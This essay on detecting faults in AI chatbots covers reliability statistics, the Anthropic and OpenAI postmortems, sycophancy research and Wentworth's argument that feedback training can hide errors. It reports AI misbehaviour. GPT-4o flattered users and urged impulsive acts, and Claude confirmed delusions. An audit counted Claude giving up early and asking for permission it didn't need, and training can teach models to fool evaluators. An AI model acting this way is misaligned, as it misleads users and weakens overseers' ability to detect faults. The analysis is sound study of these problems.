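A company may also release a product after tests in which a serious fault never appeared. Surgeons face the same situation when they have performed an operation many times without a certain complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that they use a formula often called the rule of three: after *n* patients without the event, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, as long as *n* is above 30. It follows from the chance of seeing no events in *n* patients, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*. This is roughly *e* to the power −*np*, which falls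 to 5% when *np* is about 3.

Even if 10,000 test conversations show no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 in every 10,000 conversations. At 50 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 15,000 faulty conversations daily. To have a 95% chance of encountering an error that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, testers would need to hold about 300,000 conversations, and they would still have to recognise the error.

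Engineers of critical systems often want more confidence than that. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it takes 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and 46,000 to be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they point out is hard to arrange for office products because these often change how people work.

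This arithmetic helps the case for learning from use, since a product with a billion uses a day reaches 300,000 uses in less than half a minute. But a company that relies on complaints knows only about the errors that users report. If users report 1% of errors, a million uses without a complaint show only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If they reported every error, the limit would be 3 in a million.

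Updates are another difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini note that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. Under this rule, an AI company would lose its safety record every time it updated its model. A busy product could rebuild the record within hours for faults that users notice at once, but not for faults like the one behind the tenant's lost deposit.

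### Starting with a few users

In a staged release to a fraction *f* of users, *fU* replaces *U*. Detection takes 1/*f* times as long, the number harmed before detection is still *k* / *r*, and the number harmed during the fix is *f* times what it would be in a full release. If the faulty update to the product with a billion uses a day first goes to 1% of users, detection takes 10 days instead of 2.4 hours. The error still harms 1,000 people before detection, but it harms 300 instead of 30,000 during the three-day fix, so the total drops from 31,000 to 1,300.

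The company gets this benefit only if it waits. After one day at 1%, the error has harmed 100 people and produced one report on average, and the chance that it has produced none is more than one in three. If the company takes a day without reports as a good sign and gives the update to everyone, nearly the full 30,000 cases will still occur while it fixes the error. For harm with an eight-month delay, the first stage would have to last more than eight months.

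Who gets the update first also matters. Anderson mentions a well-known experience in software testing: one person tests a program until it seems very reliable, then a second person quickly finds several more bugs. If the first 1% of users are employees or enthusiasts, they may never do what triggers the error. Choosing them at random avoids most of this problem and makes the other 99% a comparison group. However, the comparison reveals only what the update changed, so it misses errors that were already in the old version and harm both groups alike.

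### Does wide use find every fault?

Some optimists expect enough users not only to find errors faster but to find practically all of them. The programmer Eric Raymond turned this idea into a slogan for software whose code anyone can read. Anderson quotes the slogan in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* as "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow".

The best-known evidence on how rarely a software fault can surface is Ed Adams's 1984 analysis of several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) groups those faults by how often a user could expect to meet each one. About a third would surface once in 5,000 years of use. Faults that would surface at most once in 1,580 years accounted for 61.6% of all fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would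 see. The faults that users would meet most often accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

Much of this supports the optimists. A million copies of a program in constant use accumulate 5,000 years of running time in less than two days. Use also tends to reveal the most troublesome faults first. Cobb and Mills calculate that testing a program the way people will use it improves reliability about 21 times as efficiently as testing every path through the code, though they wanted companies to do this before release. But Adams, like the researchers who studied drug withdrawals, could count only what somebody had reported. He also found that most failures came from mistakes programmers had introduced while trying to fix something else, so frequent correction can keep introducing new errors.

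Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on a program's failure rate after long use. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and programmers remove it after the first failure. The chance that it survives an amount of use *t* is *e* to the power −λ*t*, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ times that chance. This contribution is small when λ is high, because the fault has almost certainly been removed, and when λ is very low, because the fault rarely causes failures. It is largest at λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*), with *e* about 2.718. A program that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*). If programmers need to see *d* failures before they can remove a fault, the limit is *d* times as high.

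In the model above, *d* is *k* / *r*, or 1,000. After *D* days, the product has been used *UD* times, and multiplying the limit by *U* uses a day gives at most *dN*/(*eD*) failures a day. The number of users cancels out again, so a product that started with 100 such faults could still be harming about 100 people a day after a year, whether it has a million uses a day or a billion. Each user of the larger product is much safer.

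Real products may do better than this limit, and Bishop and Bloomfield found that it held up fairly well in experiments on programs with 31 known faults. They assume that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. That is a reasonable approximation for ordinary programs, at least over the long run, but it is less reasonable for a language model, because training that corrects one kind of answer can change answers on other subjects.

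The number of separate faults may matter more than the overall rate of harm. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each surfacing once in a billion hours. The system fails every 1,000 hours, yet someone who tests it for a million hours has about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a given bug. He was worried about attackers, who need to find just one bug the defenders missed.

The same pattern makes ordinary errors harder to discover. If the 10,000 daily cases in the largest product come from a million different errors instead of one, each occurring once in 100 billion uses, any one of them takes about 274 years to collect ten reports. A chatbot that gives a different wrong answer to every unusual question is closer to this case than to the single faulty update. More users give staff more reports to compare, but to avoid this delay staff still have to see what the scattered reports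 have in common and treat them as one error.

Heartbleed is the best-known fault that wide use failed to reveal. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic, and it remained in released versions from March 2012 until April 2014. To check that another computer was still connected, a computer could send it a short message and state the message's length, and the other computer would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was very long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and secret keys. Researchers later scanned the web and estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had initially been vulnerable.

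Ordinary visitors had no reason to send a message with a false length, so even billions of normal connections would not have triggered the Heartbleed fault. When somebody exploited it, the server kept working and its owner saw nothing unusual. Heartbleed is a hard test of learning from use because it was a security hole, but the code had also been open for any expert to read. Anderson had argued years earlier that the safety of code depends on the scrutiny it actually receives, not the scrutiny it could receive. Security researchers finally found the mistake by looking for weaknesses in the software, and the 500 most popular websites had all closed the hole within 48 hours of the announcement.

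## What monitoring and user complaints catch in practice

Few users of a chatbot go looking for faults the way those security researchers did, so the company that runs it has to rely on its own tests and on complaints. Anthropic has described in detail how well that worked for Claude, its family of AI models, in two postmortems (engineers' accounts of what went wrong and why) that cover six faults in total. Anthropic chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't check most of the dates. Still, much of what it admitted is embarrassing, and some users had their own records of the second set of faults.

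### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in much longer texts, and its system mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misdirected, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

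The second fault corrupted the output. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

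A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It let different parts of the calculation run at different levels of precision, so they could give different results for which word was most likely. In late August Anthropic corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper compiler fault. That fault sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely words return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

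Anthropic undid the misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September it released corrected routing and rolled back the faulty word-picking code for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the same fault. The corrected routing reached the last customers, those using Claude through Amazon's cloud, by 18 September.

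### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic already used most of the safeguards that optimists recommend. It ran benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers) and safety tests, tracked performance metrics, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to a small canary group first. The company says its tests "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting, and that it had relied too heavily on tests with noisy results.

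Some invented figures show how much noise matters. Suppose Claude normally fails 20% of benchmark tasks, and a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.08 percentage points. By the rule for sizing A/B tests, detecting that rise takes about 4 million tasks for each version. If 16% were misrouted, 10,000 would be enough. Anthropic also wasn't continuously running its quality tests on the live servers, where the misrouting happened, but it has since promised to.

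Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes further hid the faults. If a coding model makes a mistake, sees an error message and fixes it, the benchmark records a success. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an opinion piece on the later faults, argues that this is why scores can look normal while users feel a decline. It describes long sessions in which many small losses of quality add up without changing the final pass rate.

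Canary groups are good at catching changes that do obvious damage soon after release. But the routing fault affected fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, then got much worse because of a different change that nobody thought was risky.

Privacy was another obstacle. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company therefore could not simply search its records for bad answers, and engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. This seriously limits the optimists' second premise. Telemetry can count errors and measure delays without anyone reading a conversation, but it may miss a plausible answer of poor quality. Looser rules would put users' privacy at risk. Under the current rules, a user who presses the thumbs-down button gives engineers a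 case to examine as well as a complaint, so the share of users who report errors matters even more.

Staff knew that complaints were rising but had trouble tracing them to a cause. The three faults produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change that worsened the misrouting, Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Engineers at an AI company may make several changes in a week to a product whose answers vary anyway, so a user's complaint that Claude has got worse is little help in identifying which change is responsible.

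### Three more in spring 2026

The promised improvements did not prevent a second episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three faults in Claude Code and related products. The faults were in the software around the models, which were unchanged. This software sets how long a model reasons, what it retains of its earlier work and what standing instructions it gets.

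On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but in Anthropic's tests the medium setting gave only slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. This is a borderline case of an error because Anthropic made the change deliberately and announced it inside the product, but misjudged its effect on users and later called it "the wrong tradeoff". Users soon began to complain. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, so anyone judging by their settings alone would have thought they were content. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April because of customer feedback.

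The second fault was an ordinary programming mistake. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each change to a program. On 26 March Anthropic released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead, the feature cleared it again at every later step of the session. Claude kept working without that record and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

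The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

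Afterwards Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it was given the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore catch some errors before any user meets them, which would help the optimists' case more than faster complaints would. But this was one bug, in code Anthropic already knew was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise over a month of correct code.

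The last fault was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the other complaints, engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic found this fault through testing within four days of the release, but it ran the broader tests because users had been complaining for weeks about other problems.

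### An audit from outside

On 2 April, while the bug that discarded reasoning was still active, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted a public complaint that Claude Code could no longer handle complex engineering. VentureBeat reports that the analysis behind the complaint covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file). It found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Her team also counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. According to TechRadar, that count rose from zero in early March to around ten a day afterwards.

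The audit was possible because Claude Code stores a full record of each session on the user's own computer. Users can search their own conversations without raising the privacy problem that held up Anthropic's engineers. Most, however, would have found too little to search. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Issue*, who claimed to have written the report, said that the program deleted old records after 20 days unless the user changed a setting. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Laurenzo asked Anthropic to show how much reasoning went into each request so that users could monitor it themselves.

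The audit has weaknesses as evidence. According to its text, it was produced by Claude Opus 4.6, the tool under suspicion. It also dates a fall of about 67% in the depth of reasoning to late February, before any fault that Anthropic has confirmed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April that the program had begun hiding Claude's reasoning, which also kept it out of the stored records, and that the analysis might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That is a fair objection to the 67% figure, but it doesn't explain why Claude was editing files with less research. A commenter suggested instead that the team had let so many AI agents write so much code that any model would have struggled with it. One team's records can't settle this, because nobody ran the old and new versions on the same work.

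Cherny's explanation was incomplete. He pointed to two deliberate settings changes, one in February and the lower reasoning default in March, and told users how to turn the reasoning back up. The commenter who claimed authorship said the team had already done so. Cherny's reply did not mention the bug that discarded reasoning, which had been active for 11 days by then and which Anthropic fixed four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the audit closely match the three faults Anthropic later confirmed, though the postmortem does not support every claim in the audit.

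### How long each fault lasted

Anthropic does not give the exact date on which it recognised each fault, so the table uses the date of the first fix as the latest possible date of recognition.

| Fault | Start | First complaints | Recognition | Fix | Start to last fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | By 4 September | 4 September, everywhere by 18 September | 44 days |
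| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Late August, not dated separately | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August, not dated separately | By 4 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 17 or 18 days |
| Lower reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | By 7 April | 7 April | 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
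| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The faults lasted from four days to a little over six weeks. Complaints prompted both investigations, and Anthropic does not mention an earlier alarm from its own monitoring in either case. It says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed" it to find and fix the 2026 problems.

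Much of the time went to working out whether complaints reflected a real fault and what had caused it. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month because the first reports looked like ordinary complaints. In early March 2026, it began looking into reports but could not at first reproduce what users described. Finding the cause of the bug that discarded reasoning took at least half of the 15 days it was active. Once engineers knew which change had caused a problem, they could often simply reverse it.

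The dates of first complaints are the least reliable in the table, since people complain about AI models whether or not anything has changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that such complaints were constant and that the models mostly did not change. He was probably right about most of the complaints, which makes it easy for a company to dismiss the justified ones.

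Some of the most prominent evidence in 2026 was also poor. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. BridgeMind also posted when none of the three faults was active, two days after Anthropic had fixed the second and four days before the third began. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints for Fortune in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* during the same interval, so dating the faults by the volume of public anger would have given the wrong week.

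Independent monitoring did no better. On the day of Cherny's reply, a Hacker News commenter noted that Marginlab, which tests Claude Code every day, was reporting no problem, although two of the three faults were active.

### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI had much the same experience with Codex, its rival programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. Public complaints had grown for several weeks after OpenAI released a new model in September 2025, but the team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product metrics. It assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one at a time. It also changed the feedback command so that staff could trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

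The team found several small faults, including a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large one. Telemetry was more useful here than at Anthropic. The team modelled which conditions were associated with users leaving. The results gave some support to tests that showed slightly worse performance on older hardware, which the team then took out of service.

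At least one fault survived that search. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security change in the version of 1 October 2025 altered the settings that Codex passed to programs it started. Those programs fell back on other ways of working, with no obvious error message. The fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it. By Fitch's own account, the fault had gone unexplained for 99 days and was fixed the day after the report.

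A harmless case from 2026 shows how slowly a company can find the cause of a problem when quality doesn't visibly drop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that, beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. No test score fell and no single change stood out. Gizmodo reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after that model's launch, which OpenAI measured because a safety researcher kept seeing the word and suggested counting it. The company was not very concerned. By March 2026 some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", and according to Gizmodo, OpenAI found the cause only then, through further analysis. Months after counting the word, it traced the habit to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

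The Chinese developer Zhipu has also published an account of faults in its GLM-5 models, which handle hundreds of millions of calls a day from coding tools. There too, users noticed the symptoms. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a secondary summary, says they reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks.

### Weeks against years

Comparison with medicine gives fair grounds for optimism. The slowest of Anthropic's six faults lasted 44 days from its start to the last fix, while the median withdrawn drug stayed on the market for 18 years. Even the Codex fault's 99 days would be very quick for a drug withdrawal. The companies' tests performed badly, but user complaints made up for much of that, and engineers could reverse a change within days of identifying it.

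The comparison makes software look better than it should, though, because these faults were unusually easy for users to notice. Most of the people complaining were programmers, who could see that a program didn't run or that Claude had lost track of its task. They used the tool daily and remembered how it had worked a month earlier. They paid for it, knew where to complain, and in a few cases could analyse their own records. They also disliked the faults, whereas many users enjoyed the flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 produced.

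Many users doubted themselves first. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It also reports that some customers felt "gaslit". Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning while a fault is active, because a detailed explanation weeks later comes too late to protect their work. Telling users to check their own settings may also discourage them from reporting faults the company needs to know about.

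Users with less expertise would have given Anthropic much less information. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws and would put serious defects into working products. Anthropic also gets less information when nobody is watching the model work. One user quoted by InfoQ said that someone working alongside the model will easily notice a drop in quality, but that in an automated process it can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

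Complaints of this kind also depend on a decline in quality. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude models introduced a security weakness in about half of all coding tasks: 50% for Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Opus 4.1 and 52% for Opus 4.7. The models differ by only a point or two, which is weak evidence of the recent trouble, though Nolan presents the figures as a sign of it. The figures fit better with a flaw that had been there all along, which a user comparing April's code with February's would have had no reason to report.

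## Errors that users like and training can hide

Users have much less reason to report a chatbot that agrees with them too readily than a programming tool that malfunctions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

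### The GPT-4o update

The fault came from training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

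But people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

Some invented scores show how user ratings, though a useful signal, can lead training to favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training starts to favor the flattering answer once the ratings' weight passes one-third, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

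OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and users given the new version in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

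The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, and the technical part of the fix took roughly two more.

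This is a success for learning from use because, within days, public release exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests and expert reviewers had failed to identify. Most users were not looking for a difference, since OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and had published little about what it changed. The company concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems that its evaluations miss.

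The same episode counts against telemetry, because real users had also tried the model in the A/B test and their reactions had favoured the release. Testing it on ten times as many people would only have made OpenAI more certain that they liked the update. A staged release would also have failed if the company had widened it whenever the ratings held up. OpenAI does not say which signals changed its mind over the weekend, or whether the ratings ever turned negative. It did thank the people who had "spoken up", so written complaints may have alerted it to a problem that the ratings did not show.

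OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. This would give testers' unease more weight than it had in April. It also requires managers to hold back a product that users appear to prefer, based on evidence they can't easily measure.

The problem was also discovered quickly because the change was so large. OpenAI called the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Restoring the old version brought back whatever level of sycophancy had been normal before, which nobody could notice by comparing one week with the next. Researchers had been studying the tendency since at least 2023.

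### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy by comparing 11 leading models with people on 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

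The accounts of quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged at fault, and the models sided with those writers in 51% of cases. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

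Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in the dilemma of a poster whom the forum's community had blamed, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a live model, which the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

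The table shows the effect of the sycophantic reply relative to the critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) | +0.90 |
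| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) | +0.46 |

Neither the tone nor the stated author made a significant difference to the first two outcomes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after critical replies, but only 50% after sycophantic ones. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more, were more willing to use it again, and often described it as objective or fair.

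Every participant got either endorsement or criticism, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, no outsider had judged the participants' quarrels, so some of those who became surer that they were right may have been correct. The experiments also measured intentions just after the advice, and those intentions may fade or never lead to action.

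Even so, they show what an ordinary product test would have picked. The rule for sizing A/B tests also works for ratings if you replace *b*(1 − *b*) with the variance of the ratings. Based on the confidence intervals for the live chats, a company would need roughly 150 people in each group to detect that users rate the sycophantic model higher, and about 250 in each group to detect that the model makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Any company with millions of users could easily detect both effects, but telemetry normally records only the first, so someone has to think to ask about the second.

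### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked a question of this kind about real use of Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors were at other institutions. The team calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could push someone in any of these directions.

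Disempowerment potential is much weaker than harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about an illness. Every consultation therefore has disempowerment potential, but whether the patient suffers depends on what the doctor does. The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does later.

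They used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without having researchers read them, which partly overcomes the privacy obstacle that Anthropic's engineers met when they looked for bad answers. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, along with those where the user had malicious aims.
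2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential.
3. Opus wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic reports severe cases at rates of about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In severe cases of distorted beliefs, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were prophets or that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. It seldom invented false information, and most often it emphatically agreed with what the user already believed. In cases involving value judgments, it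 called a user's partner "toxic" or told the user to leave. In cases involving actions, it wrote messages to lovers and relatives that users seem to have sent word for word.

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rates also vary by use. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Programmers, whose complaints were so useful to Anthropic and OpenAI, are therefore less likely to find this problem.

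The classification is approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise. When they compared Opus's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, which is not a very strict test on a four-level scale. If Opus rated even 5% of the moderate cases of distorted belief as severe, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the severe total.

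### What the thumbs recorded

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole sample. The share was higher in all three categories for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so low ratings would have been a poor guide to finding them.

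Part of the difference may be due to timing. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common during the year. Flagged conversations would therefore come disproportionately from months when users rated everything more generously, which could explain a gap of up to about four percentage points. Sharma and colleagues checked that the pattern held across subjects, but they don't report a comparison within months. They also can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

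Approval fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them and the conversation contained signs that Claude had distorted their value judgments or actions. Some people who had sent a message drafted by Claude came back to say that "it wasn't me". The drop in approval is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly.

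Users who had adopted a false belief continued to rate the conversations above the baseline. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could catch a message the user regrets a week later, but it would miss a false belief while the user is still grateful for it.

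Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these models, partly because it continued gradually for months, whereas a change of model alone would have produced a sudden step. More frequent discussion of personal subjects can explain only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude improved at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have clicked thumbs-down over simple failures, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

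So nobody knows whether the model got worse, its users changed or different people started clicking the buttons. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. That would fit with changes among users, but Anthropic also says sycophancy explains only part of the problem.

### Whether training repairs faults or hides them

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that learning from feedback can make errors harder to find. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn to stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer and fewer errors, while customers have as much trouble as before, and over time probably more.

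Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they approve of. People systematically overlook certain kinds of mistake, so the training will favour those mistakes over ones they would catch, even if the model is not very capable and has no intention to deceive. His example, which Korzekwa also used, is the simulated robot that only seemed to grasp an object. He fears that a company will train away the visible problems of a very powerful AI, then get no warning before a catastrophic one.

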